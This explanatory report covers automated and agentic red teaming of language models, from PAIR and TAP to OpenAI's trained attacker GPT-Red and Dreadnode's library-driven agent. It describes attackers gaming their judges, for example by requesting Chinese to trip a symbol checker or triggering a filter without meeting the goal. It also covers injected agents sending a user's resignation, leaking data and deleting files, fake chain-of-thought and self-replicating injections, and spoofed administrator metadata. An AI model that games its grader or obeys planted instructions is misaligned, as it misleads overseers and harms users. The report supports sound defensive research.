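# Agentic red teaming: AI systems that attack other AI systems, and how far their results can be trusted

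## What red teaming is and how AI agents came to do it

Red teaming means attacking a system in its owner's interest, to find its faults before others do. The name comes from American military exercises of the early 1960s, in which a red team played the Soviet side and a blue team the American one. Computer security adopted the term for people who break into an organisation's networks at its request and report how they did it. In the early 2020s AI developers began to use it for attacks on their own models, especially large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote the definition in a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The term fits AI testing only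 loosely. *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that some experts see hostile prompting as closer to stress testing software than to a staged break-in.

In a red-teaming exercise, the attacker is the person, model or agent that makes the attacks, and the target is the model or product under attack (some papers write "defender" or "victim"). The goal is the particular failure that the attacker tries to cause. A judge, which may be a program, a model or a person, decides whether that failure happened. The attempt budget limits how many tries, or how much computing, the attacker may use. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) defines the task as finding a prompt P such that JUDGE(P, R) = 1, where R is a reply that the target generates from P. The reply is sampled at random,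 so a prompt that fails once may work the next time. Under this definition, an attack succeeds if and only if the judge outputs 1.

Testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attempts that the judge records as successes or the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeds. A common version of the second is ASR@k, the share of scenarios that the attacker breaks at least once within k attempts. The two rates can differ widely. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the rate per attempt would be 10%, but ASR@10 would be about 65%. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies*, add that a rate is specific to the session that produced it and may not be reproducible.

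### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and a harmless example

Most attacks on language models fall into two types. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer's policy forbids, such as instructions for a crime. A prompt injection is planted text containing instructions that a model follows against its user's or developer's wishes, whatever those instructions are. The injection is direct when the attacker types it into the conversation, as in Gandalf, an online game from the security firm Lakera in which players try to get a chatbot to reveal a password it has been told to protect. The injection is indirect when it arrives in an email, a web page, a file or the output of a tool. Indirect injection matters more as models take on more work, because an assistant that reads its user's email also reads messages from strangers.

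*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes tests of whether a model would obey stray instructions in material it had fetched. One harmless goal was to make the target urge the user to exercise every day. The attacker, a language model, received this goal with a plain sample attack and wrote its own version, a short text addressed to any AI that might read it. The researchers' software inserted that text into a web page or a tool result, which the target, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, read while answering a user's question about something else. The judge, another language model, then received the target's reply and was asked only whether it urged daily exercise. The judge's probability of answering "yes" became the score.

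This test is harmless, but a "yes" still reveals a real fault, since a model that recommends exercise because a web page told it to may follow worse instructions too. The result also depends heavily on what the judge is asked. If the user had asked for health advice, recommending daily exercise would have been a good answer, but the judge would still have said yes. Beutel and colleagues therefore asked for goals that were random and irrelevant to what users wanted.

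### Three practices under one name

An AI agent is a language model combined with a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Writers use "agentic red teaming" for three practices that differ in what the agent does.

In agentic red teaming, the agent is often the target. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) uses the phrase for tests of whether an agent will exceed its permissions or act on a corrupted memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the tester has to assess the whole sequence of actions in such tests, because steps that look harmless one by one can add up to harm.

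In computer security, the AI agent carries out the attack, and its target need not contain any AI. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) uses "Red-Teaming" as its category for AI systems that probe networks and software for weaknesses and exploit them. *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (2026) examines 12 open-source systems of this kind, which it calls "agentic-red-teams".

In this report, agentic red teaming means that an AI agent chooses, runs and revises attacks on another AI system. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes the attacker as an agent that observes the target's behaviour and chooses how to intervene in the interaction. The target can be a plain chatbot or another agent, as in *Agent Against Agent* (2026), where one agent looks for prompt injections that another will follow.

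### How the work passed from people to machines

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran one of the best-documented exercises with people in every role. Their paper, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), reports on 324 American crowdworkers who made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of several sizes and designs. Workers picked a topic, wrote the messages, chose the more harmful of two candidate replies at each turn, and at the end rated the success of their own attack from 0 to 4. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks.

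OpenAI began using outside experts to red team its models in early 2022, starting with the image generator DALL·E 2. Experts can notice faults that nobody thought to list. For example, testers of GPT-4o's speech found that the model sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's own voice. Ahmad and colleagues concede that such testing takes a great deal of time and money, and that it can harm the testers, who must think like adversaries and read the model's output.

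In an experiment at DeepMind earlier in 2022, models had already written the tests and marked the replies, though people still decided what kind of failure to look for. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, prompted a language model to produce questions one might ask someone, and sampled half a million of them. They put the questions to a chatbot built on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, and a smaller model trained to recognise offensive text marked the replies. It flagged 18,444 replies, or 3.7%, as offensive.

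The researchers also trained the question-writer by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The trained version drew an offensive reply more than 40% of the time, a tenfold increase. It did this largely by asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible". Because the questions were so similar, each success revealed less about the chatbot's weaknesses. Later work has faced the same trade-off between how often attacks succeed and how much each success reveals.

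The next step was **revising a failed attack**. None of the half-million questions was revised in light of the target's answer. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), a method from Chao and colleagues, adds that revision. An attacking model writes a prompt, the target replies, and a judge scores the pair. If the score is 0, the attacking model receives the prompt, reply and score and writes a new prompt. The attacking model sees the whole history, while the target sees only the current prompt. By default, PAIR runs 30 of these streams in parallel for at most three rounds each, so it sends the target at most 90 queries per goal.

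PAIR jailbroke the open model Vicuna on 88% of 100 harmful goals, with an average of ten queries per success. An earlier method, which searched for effective strings of characters, was allowed about 256,000 queries per goal and reached 56%. PAIR's success rate was 48% against a version of GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 and zero against Claude 2. These results are for models from 2023 and early 2024 and can't be applied to current ones. The adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in light of the target's responses instead of taking it from a fixed list, has remained in use. Later research also used adaptive attacks to test defences. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a test of twelve defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their original reports. Once the attacker adapted, attacks on most of the twelve succeeded more than 90% of the time.

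**Deciding which drafts deserve a try** was the contribution of Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*. Their method, TAP, has the attacking model write several variations at each round. An evaluating model discards those unlikely to work before the target sees them, and after the replies come in it keeps only the most promising for the next round. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of goals with 28.8 queries on average, against 60% and 37.7 queries for PAIR. Removing parts of the method showed what each was worth. With one variation per round instead of several, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%; without the discarding, success stayed within 12 points but the number of queries nearly doubled. (The 60% for PAIR here and the 48% that its own designers measured come from different goals and different judges, which is a fair warning about comparing rates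 across papers.)

**Keeping the attacks varied** was still a human job. Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) object in *Rainbow Teaming* that PAIR and TAP start from a goal somebody has written, so a tester who wants twice as many distinct prompts has twice as much writing to do. Rainbow Teaming starts instead from a grid, with ten categories of risk along one side and ten styles of attack along the other. At each step the software takes a prompt from one cell and picks another cell, and a model rewrites the prompt to fit there. The target answers both the new prompt and the one already in that cell. A judge decides which reply is more harmful, and the prompt that produced it keeps the cell. An attack that works for one category of risk can become the starting point for an attack in another.

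After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 prompts in the grid worked against two small Llama models. That figure describes a final, selected collection of prompts, so it is not comparable to PAIR's 88%. The grid shows coverage, which can mean either how many of the distinct ways to attack a target the tester tried or how many of them worked. Here the tester tried all 100 combinations, and about 92 worked. People chose those combinations, so the grid would not show that an eleventh style of attack was missing.

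**Inventing the goals, and the test for each goal,** passed to the machine with Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI. A language model wrote the goals in batches, each with its own criterion, like the one about daily exercise. A second model then learned by reinforcement to carry them out. Its reward was a product of four scores:

R = success × closeness to the sample attack × difference from earlier attacks × brevity

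Because the scores are multiplied, a high score on one cannot make up for failure on another. The closeness score applies only to the first attack in a series, and the difference score only to later ones. To measure difference, the researchers turned each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, removed the part that encodes the topic, and compared what remained, so the same trick on a new topic scored low for difference. In their jailbreak tests, an attacker trained only for success succeeded 96% of the time but showed almost no variety (0.02 on their scale). An untrained attacker scored 0.24 for variety but succeeded only 1% of the time. The full method succeeded 79% of the time and scored 0.14 for variety.

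An attacker looks like an agent when it has to hold a conversation. Ordinary users rarely craft one perfect prompt; when they are refused, they try another way. *Automated Red Teaming with GOAT* (Pavlova, Brinkman and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker built at Meta that does the same, and calls it "agentic". Its instructions describe seven techniques, including fictional framing and hiding a forbidden request among innocent ones. Before each message, it writes down what it observed in the last reply, how it is progressing towards the goal, and a strategy, which may combine several techniques. A separate judge examines the conversation afterwards. With at most five turns per conversation and ten conversations per goal, GOAT got at least one unsafe reply for 97% of goals from Llama 3.1 8B and 88% from GPT-4 Turbo. A version of the paper presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025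 reports 94% for GPT-4o.

By then these methods were also available as ready-made software. Garak, from the chipmaker Nvidia, probes language models for known weaknesses. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's toolkit of the same name, which includes connections to targets, converters that translate or disguise a prompt, scorers that act as judges, a memory of every exchange, and orchestrators that combine these into an attack. It can run PAIR and TAP, among other attacks. PyRIT's attacking bot, running on GPT-4o, extracted the passwords from the first four of Gandalf's ten levels. Microsoft's testers used the toolkit in more than 100 operations, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) says it moved them from "fully manual probing" to human work with automated support.

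**Choosing the attack method and remembering what worked** are the most recent tasks that AI agents have taken over. The attacker in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* is an agent with a set of tools, and it can run all of PAIR as one of its methods. It needed a budget of 30 queries per objective to succeed on half of 100 harmful cyber objectives, while PAIR alone needed 131 on the same set. The attacker in *Agent Against Agent* has a long-term memory, such as a library of strategies, that it can use in later tests.

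Most of these agents are general-purpose models given instructions, so a person still has to tell them which tactics exist. A model trained to attack can learn tactics from the results of its own attacks. Perez et al. and Beutel et al. tried this on a small scale, and GPT-Red, an attacker trained against the models it tests, does it on a larger one.

### When the tester is an AI system

The most obvious change is that attacks became faster and cheaper. Ganguli and colleagues paid most of their workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so an attempt cost at least $1.50 whether or not it succeeded. On average, a successful PAIR attack on Vicuna took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. Some automated tests cost more, because a single trial of one agent against another can take many rounds. *Agent Against Agent* set its system's structure by hand because an automatic search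 over designs would have needed too many queries.

Because automated attempts take little effort, a machine can repeat an attack until it is clear how often it causes a failure. A person who sees the failure once cannot tell whether it happens every time or one time in a thousand. But more attempts do not by themselves produce more inventive attacks. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) acknowledges that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that do not work.

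*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) compares the instructions given to human and AI testers and finds that one of the sharpest differences is the judge's role. Human testers' attacks are evaluated afterward, while agents use the evaluation to guide the attack. A wrong verdict on a crowdworker's conversation therefore affects one record. In PAIR, a false "success" ends the search and is counted as a jailbreak, while a false "failure" makes the attacker rewrite a prompt that had worked. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority verdict of three experts on 100 exchanges. The judge they chose, Llama Guard, wrongly reported a jailbreak in 7% of the harmless cases and missed 47% of the real ones. They preferred it because it raised the fewest false alarms among the judges with competitive accuracy, but this choice probably makes their published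 success rates too low.

The judge's errors matter more when the attacker is trained, because the attacker learns to do whatever the judge rewards. In jailbreak tests by Beutel and colleagues, the reward combined a general filter for unsafe text with a check on whether the attack had met its assigned goal. The attacker learned to trigger the filter, mostly without meeting the goal. The full method succeeded 79% of the time when measured by the filter, but only about 3% when measured by the assigned goal. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the grader rather than in the target.

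The attacker's behavior therefore has to be measured too. A model with ordinary safety training may refuse to attack, so Beutel and colleagues used models without it, as GOAT did. Three training runs of the same method can also produce quite different attackers. One of the rival methods that Beutel and colleagues tested had an average success rate of 69%, with a spread of 42 percentage points either way. Human testers vary as well, as the 50 prolific crowdworkers show. But 324 people have different habits, while a thousand runs of one agent may all miss the same kind of attack. A campaign that finds no failure gives the same result whether the target was sound or the attacker never tried an attack that would have worked.

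## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against the models it tests

In December 2025, a year after Beutel and colleagues published their work on trained attackers, OpenAI described an attacker it had trained to attack one product, the agent in the ChatGPT Atlas web browser. The agent reads pages, clicks and types for the user, often on sites where the user has logged in. An injection that takes over the agent can do much of what the user could, such as sending an email or moving money.

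OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains why the company chose reinforcement learning. A harmful task in a browser may take tens or even hundreds of steps, and it becomes clear whether the attack worked only at the end. Reinforcement learning can handle this because it needs only a score for the whole attempt, not a worked example of a good attack.

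The attacker can also test drafts of an injection while it is still reasoning, before it is scored. It sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the Atlas agent as if the agent had come across the draft and returns a full record of what the agent thought and did. The attacker can then revise the draft and run the simulation again, several times if necessary. The record is more useful than a pass-or-fail result because it can show whether the agent overlooked the planted text, noticed it and distrusted it, or started to follow it and got stuck.

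That record includes the target's private reasoning, the notes a model writes before it acts, which OpenAI does not show to users. OpenAI gave the attacker these notes to keep it ahead of attackers outside the company. They help the attacker find faults, but they also make its results a poor guide to how easily an outsider would find the same ones.

OpenAI describes one example in detail. The attacker planted an email in a user's inbox, and the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email, obeyed it, and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the reply. OpenAI says the attacker also found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red teaming or in outside reports. The company trained a new version of the agent against the attacks and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI gives no success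 rate, so the example shows that the method finds serious faults, but not how often.

### How GPT-Red makes an attack

GPT-Red, which OpenAI presented in July 2026, extends the approach from one browser agent to many kinds of target. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained it with roughly as much computing power as the company uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a production model. They call this the largest documented safety training run.

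Most exercises begin with one of OpenAI's ordinary training tasks, such as answering a question from a web search, scheduling an appointment or repairing a program. The researchers' software interrupts the target partway through and lets GPT-Red write in one place, such as the text of a single search result, the body of an email or a few unimportant files. GPT-Red also receives a goal, such as getting the target to send simulated private data to an outside address. It usually sees the user's latest message and the original content of the place it may edit. It cannot edit files that carry authority, such as the AGENTS.md file in which users leave standing instructions for a coding agent.

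GPT-Red has a terminal, in which it can write files and run programs, and a tool for querying the target. It saves a draft attack in a file and gives the file's location to the query tool. The harness then inserts the draft in the permitted spot, lets the target continue from that point, and returns a record of what the target did along with feedback from judge models. It often also returns log-likelihoods, which show how probable each piece of the target's output was. These can reveal progress even when a draft fails, because the draft may still have made the wanted action more likely. GPT-Red edits the file and tries again until it accepts a draft or runs out of time, then submits a final attack.

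In one of the printed examples, the target had to find the European car brand that came first in a message. GPT-Red wrote five versions of a message containing two brands, each presenting the first brand as something other than part of the message. It then wrote a short program that sent each version to the target five times. The target gave the wrong brand in all five runs for four of the versions, but only once for the fifth. GPT-Red submitted one of the four. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, repeating the test made it less likely that GPT-Red would choose a version that had worked once by luck.

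### Queries in sequence and queries in isolation

PAIR had already shown that an attacker can improve a prompt by reading the target's reply. Wallace and colleagues measured how much this helps when the number of queries is fixed. Their attacker was a model without ordinary refusal training, working from instructions alone. It tried to make the target break a higher-ranking instruction, such as a developer's order never to reveal a PIN. The attacker made either N independent attempts or N queries in a single session where it saw every result. The researchers measured the share of tasks in which it succeeded at least once. More queries helped in both conditions, but the attacker did better in a single session than with the same number of independent attempts, especially when that number was large.

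A little arithmetic shows why. If every independent attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 0.1, twenty attempts succeed at least once about 88% of the time. With p = 0.001 the figure is 2%. Independent attempts never change p: the model draws on the same habits each time, and if those habits don't suit the task, a larger budget mostly buys repeats. In a sequence, the chance of success at each query depends on what the attacker has learned so far, so the formula becomes

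1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

The sequence does better if feedback raises the chance that later attempts succeed. It may not, because an attacker can also fix on a bad idea and spend the whole session refining it. Feedback helped in this experiment, which tested one attacker on one family of tasks.

GPT-Red's search for a secret four-digit PIN is an extreme case of learning from replies. It repeatedly divided the remaining candidates into groups and queried the target to find out which group held the PIN. With ten groups each time, four queries can identify one PIN among 10,000, whereas random guessing in separate sessions would take 10,000 guesses on average. Training also improved how well the attacker used its queries. On scenarios outside its training, GPT-Red succeeded more often than GPT-5.5 when both made the same number of queries. It also tended to make more queries than GPT-5.5.

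### Training the attacker and its targets together

GPT-Red learned through self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which opponents improve by competing with each other. Wallace and colleagues set out one round of it, which in outline goes like this:

1. The software picks a task, a target model, a place for the attack and a goal.
2. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the target and submits a final one. The software discards the trial runs.
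3. A validity check examines the final attack. An invalid attack earns a reward of zero.
4. The software inserts a valid attack and lets the target continue from that point.
5. Both models receive rewards, and the training algorithm adjusts both.

GPT-Red earns its reward for an indirect injection only if the attack is valid and achieves its goal. The target has to both ignore the injection and complete the user's task. Without the second requirement, the target could resist injections by ignoring everything its tools return, which would make it useless.

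The validity check is needed because a model in training will take any route to its reward, including routes that no real adversary has. Someone who plants text on a web page controls that text, but not how the target's search tool works. An attacker that tampered with the tool would collect rewards without finding any fault worth repairing. The researchers use a mixture of programs and language models to reject such attacks, and sometimes also require that an attack stay under a certain length or match the format of a real tool result. For jailbreak exercises, they added one filter to reject prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form, such as a translation, and another to reject prompts that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

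An attacker can also obey all these rules and still cheat by exploiting the judge. In one exercise, the target's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and a program checked its replies for them. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly used ambiguous requests like this one. The car-brand attack comes close to doing the same. The target's instructions referred to the attacker's message, and the attack redefined which text counted as that message, so the "wrong" answer was arguably a fair reading of an unclear rule. The researchers judged their validity checks highly effective, but they based that judgment on a qualitative review.

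In a smaller, controlled run, the attacker's success rate rose each time it found a new strategy and fell as the target learned to resist it. The attacker began with crude orders to ignore earlier instructions and later used more elaborate attacks. Targets trained against an attacker that was also learning became robust faster and ended up more robust than targets trained against a fixed attacker, even one that could query them. This is the best evidence that self-play itself helps, because the experiment varied little besides the attacker.

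Training against more targets made the attacks more varied. In early experiments with a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as other trained attackers do, because it had no reason to keep looking once it found something that worked. When there are many targets, especially ones that resist different attacks, no single attack works on all of them, so the attacker does better if it first probes each model for weaknesses. The researchers trained one attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found for each model on the other eight. Many attacks did not work on the other models, which the researchers take as a sign that the attacker had tailored them. The replay shows that attacks differed between targets, but it is weaker evidence of how many techniques the attacker had for any one target. For that, the researchers rely on reading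 examples.

### A coding agent and a vending machine

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on targets and tasks outside its training, because success against the models it had trained with would show little more than that the training had worked. In one of these tests, a rerun of a 2025 competition, GPT-Red broke more scenarios than the human contestants had.

One of these tests used Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, running on the small model GPT-5.4 mini. In each of ten scenarios, the attacker had to get the agent to leak data. Unlike the training harness, this one let the attacker move between scenarios, choose which to try next and carry lessons from one to another. Wallace and colleagues also put an ordinary GPT-5.5 in the same harness, and they ran each attacker three times from a fresh start. The two made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red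 went on to break harder ones. Because GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of its training. However, ten scenarios and three runs are a small sample, and GPT-Red had practised on other coding tasks.

Another test targeted Vendy, an agent from the company Andon Labs that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Vendy talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders products. GPT-Red received a description of the system and three objectives: cut the price of an expensive item to the permitted minimum of $0.50, get Vendy to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

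GPT-Red first attacked a simulated Vendy. According to *GPT‑Red* (2026), OpenAI's post announcing the attacker, the simulation closely mirrored the real system and let GPT-Red see which tools the agent called. After trying many messages there, GPT-Red attacked the live machine and achieved all three objectives. Its message carried false metadata that made it seem to come from a trusted administrator. OpenAI disclosed the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when the post appeared.

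So an attack developed in simulation can work on a product in use, even when the attacker doesn't fully know the product's model and harness. Three objectives against one machine are too few to establish a general success rate. An outsider would also have needed a simulation as faithful as GPT-Red's, or had to practise on the real Vendy, where failed attempts might have attracted attention.

### The fake chain of thought

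The best-known attack to come out of the training is a class of injection that OpenAI calls "fake chain-of-thought". A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. The planted text imitates that reasoning, and the target mistakes it for its own earlier conclusions. In one case, GPT-Red wrote a search result with realistic content, followed by made-up reasoning about a policy that did not exist. The target referred to the policy as if it came from its own reasoning, and then sent out simulated user data. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* quotes Choquette-Choo comparing the trick to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already verified it.

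According to OpenAI, attacks of this class succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. On one benchmark, Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 95.9%, which means attack success fell from about 95% to about 4%. GPT-5.1 had learned to rank instructions by their source but had not trained against GPT-Red or its precursors.

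The drop is almost certainly too large to be noise. But the benchmark is a fixed collection of attacks from an attacker that had specialised in the technique, and GPT-5.6 has learned to resist attacks like these. An attacker that could study GPT-5.6 and revise the technique might do better than 4%, and the benchmark can't measure how much better.

### Scoring a model with the attacker that trained it

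OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. After GPT-Red had finished its own training, the company used it to write prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. It then tested the finished model with GPT-Red, and Sol, the flagship version, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

For this figure, GPT-Red made new attacks on the finished model and could revise them after seeing how Sol responded. OpenAI also used environments that it had kept out of training. GPT-Red had broken nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, but it rarely found a direct injection that worked on Sol. OpenAI does not think Sol achieved this by refusing more. It tested for unnecessary refusals and for general ability, and reports that normal capabilities were unaffected.

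The rate of one in 2,000, or 0.05%, is the number of successful attacks divided by the number of queries to the target, according to an August 2026 addition to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety report. Early drafts and exploratory probes therefore count as failures, and the rate doesn't show what share of scenarios GPT-Red broke. If GPT-Red spent 100 queries on each scenario and succeeded at most once in each, it broke 5% of them. If its successes were concentrated in a few scenarios, the share would be lower.

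Direct injections are also easier for the target to resist than indirect ones, which arrive through a tool and threaten, for example, an agent reading a stranger's email. GPT-Red's indirect attacks succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The rate for Sol is about 75 times its rate for direct injections. Wallace and colleagues point out that their indirect test leaves out the safeguards a product adds around the model, so a real attacker should succeed less often.

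OpenAI had also revised the grading in the direct environments to remove ambiguity and make the judge harder to exploit, which was sensible given tricks like the request for Chinese. The 0.05% rate can therefore be compared only with rates measured under the same grading, because some earlier successes may have been errors by the judge.

The more basic difficulty is that the target trained last. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red before the two were scored. In the smaller self-play run, the attacker's success fell whenever the target learned to resist its current strategy, and the attacker later found another. A test run straight after the target's training therefore measures the attacker's success at a low point. Wallace and colleagues expect each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. An attacker given time to learn from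 GPT-5.6 would be a harder test than the one behind the 0.05% result.

GPT-5.6's score against GPT-Red, a familiar attacker, may be as low as 0.05% because the model learned the general rule that text from a tool carries no authority, or because it learned to recognise how GPT-Red writes. Only the general rule would protect it from other attackers. OpenAI ran several tests relevant to this question, which differ in who wrote the attacks and whether the attacker could respond to GPT-5.6.

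| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Author | Could the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New direct injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
| New indirect injections | GPT-Red | Yes | 3.77% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
| Strong attacks and kinds of task held out of training | GPT-Red | No | The model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the set |
| Injections from the 2025 competition | People | No | The model resisted all of them, after a correction for one grading error |

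Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked over repeated trials, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also withheld from training one set of tasks in every domain and the whole domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 improved on attacks and tasks it had never seen, which is evidence that it had not merely memorised its training examples. But on at least one of these held-out sets, it resisted little more than half the attacks. Some of the remaining failures are errors in labels or grading, so a perfect score is not possible on every test. The Next Web reports that, among some of GPT-Red's strongest attacks, more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6. Because these attacks were selected, their success rates overstate the danger from a typical attempt, while the 0.05% figure understates the danger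 from the best ones.

The human attacks are the most direct test of the worry about GPT-Red's style, because GPT-Red did not write them. But people wrote them in 2025 for earlier models and could not revise them when GPT-5.6 resisted, so a clean result is a modest achievement for a new model. OpenAI also ran fixed lists of known injections. On attacks through connected services such as email, GPT-5.5 had already scored a perfect 1.000, so later models could not improve on it. On a stronger list for search and function calls, Sol scored 0.910, up from 0.697 for GPT-5.4. If the score is the share of attacks resisted, about one in eleven attacks on that list still worked.

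The table doesn't include an adaptive attacker that GPT-5.6 had not trained against, which would best show whether the model is robust in general or just familiar with GPT-Red. The system card describes a similar test for jailbreaks, in which attackers used strategies from OpenAI's internal red teaming and could probe, adapt and escalate over a whole conversation. Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5, with no clear gain. GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and multi-turn attacks. OpenAI treats the results as provisional, and jailbreaks are a different problem from prompt injections.

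Those gaps in training also limit what the 0.05% figure covers. The attacker controlled only one message during scoring, so the figure excludes attacks that build up over a conversation. GPT-Red is also weaker at hiding instructions in images. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026), OpenAI plans to keep using human testers for both kinds of attack.

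Another limit is that people still choose the attacker's goals. In June 2026, while preparing GPT-5.6, OpenAI's researchers added a requirement to the usual goals that the injection also get the target to copy it into the target's own output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the resulting attacks led agents to reproduce the planted text in emails and files, much as a computer worm spreads. In one attack, an agent also deleted a folder of reports. The attacks were all simulated, and the published examples show one agent making a copy, not a chain of agents infecting each other.

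CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that a smaller model in the style of GPT-Red, based on GPT-5.4-mini, found the email and file attacks against targets also based on GPT-5.4-mini. An ordinary GPT-5.5 in the Codex harness found a more elaborate attack on Slack, against another GPT-5.5. Less specialised attackers could therefore find the weakness once someone thought to ask for it. OpenAI has since added self-copying to the goals it uses in training. A success rate measured before a goal is added does not cover that goal.

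### Why OpenAI keeps GPT-Red to itself

OpenAI does not release GPT-Red, and it keeps the attacker separate from the models it deploys. It wants its products to gain resistance to attacks without learning to attack, and to keep that skill from people who would misuse it. GPT-Red found working attacks on all the earlier models in the GPT-5 series and broke Vendy, a working product built by another company. Anyone who had GPT-Red could use it against other agents whose owners have had no chance to prepare.

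Publishing the method also carries some risk, because Wallace and colleagues explain the training and print examples of attacks. Choquette-Choo told reporters that training a comparable attacker from the idea alone would not be trivial. The amount of computing involved supports that for now, but a weaker attacker that is still dangerous may need less.

Secrecy also makes the results harder to check. Outside researchers cannot run GPT-Red against GPT-5.6 with a different judge, measure its success by scenario instead of by query, or compare GPT-5.6 with another company's model under the same attack. TechRepublic notes that independent tests would have to establish how far the gains carry over to other applications. An outside team could run such tests without GPT-Red by using its own adaptive attacker. Because GPT-5.6 never trained against that attacker, the result would be better evidence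 of its general robustness than another round with GPT-Red.

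## An agent that assembles attacks from a library: the test of Llama Scout

Training an attacker like GPT-Red takes a great deal of computing power. In May 2026, the security firm Dreadnode presented a red-teaming agent that avoids this training. It is a general-purpose language model that works from instructions and a large library of attacks, many of which other researchers had already published.

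The operator asks in plain language for an attack, such as a TAP attack on a named model with at most ten rounds. The agent picks the functions it needs from the library, fills in the settings and writes a Python script. It then runs the script, collects the results and uploads them to Dreadnode's platform. If the operator asks for a different attack next, the agent keeps the same target and goal. It can also advise on which attack to use, suggesting TAP or PAIR for an unfamiliar target and a multi-turn attack for one that resists single prompts.

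The agent's script starts a search in which an attacking model writes prompts and a judge model scores the replies, so the agent does not usually write the attacking prompts itself.

At launch the library held more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. A transform changes the form of a prompt but keeps its goal. Some transforms, such as encoding the text, are fixed operations, while others, such as translating the request or rewriting it as role-play, need a language model. Developers do most of their safety training on ordinary English, so a model that refuses a plain request may answer the same request in another form. A scorer rates how far the reply achieved the goal, usually from 0 to 1. Dreadnode's *Quickstart* now lists more than 100 attacks and 600 transforms.

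The software then grades each result by combining its score with the type of goal. A score of 0.9 is "critical" if the target leaked a password but only "high" if it wrote something biased. The platform also matches each finding to entries in published security frameworks and produces a report.

### What the 85% is a share of

Dreadnode demonstrated the agent on Llama 4 Scout, an open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. One operator, who wrote no code, gave it 68 goals, some about harmful content and others about bias. The agent used three attacks: TAP, a related method called Graph of Attacks with Pruning (GAP), and Crescendo, which opens with innocent questions and escalates over a conversation. It tried them with four transforms and without any. In about three hours it ran 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials.

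The test was fast partly because the selection was small. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* notes that a full assessment takes days, and that results on a mid-sized model from 2025 reveal little about current frontier systems.

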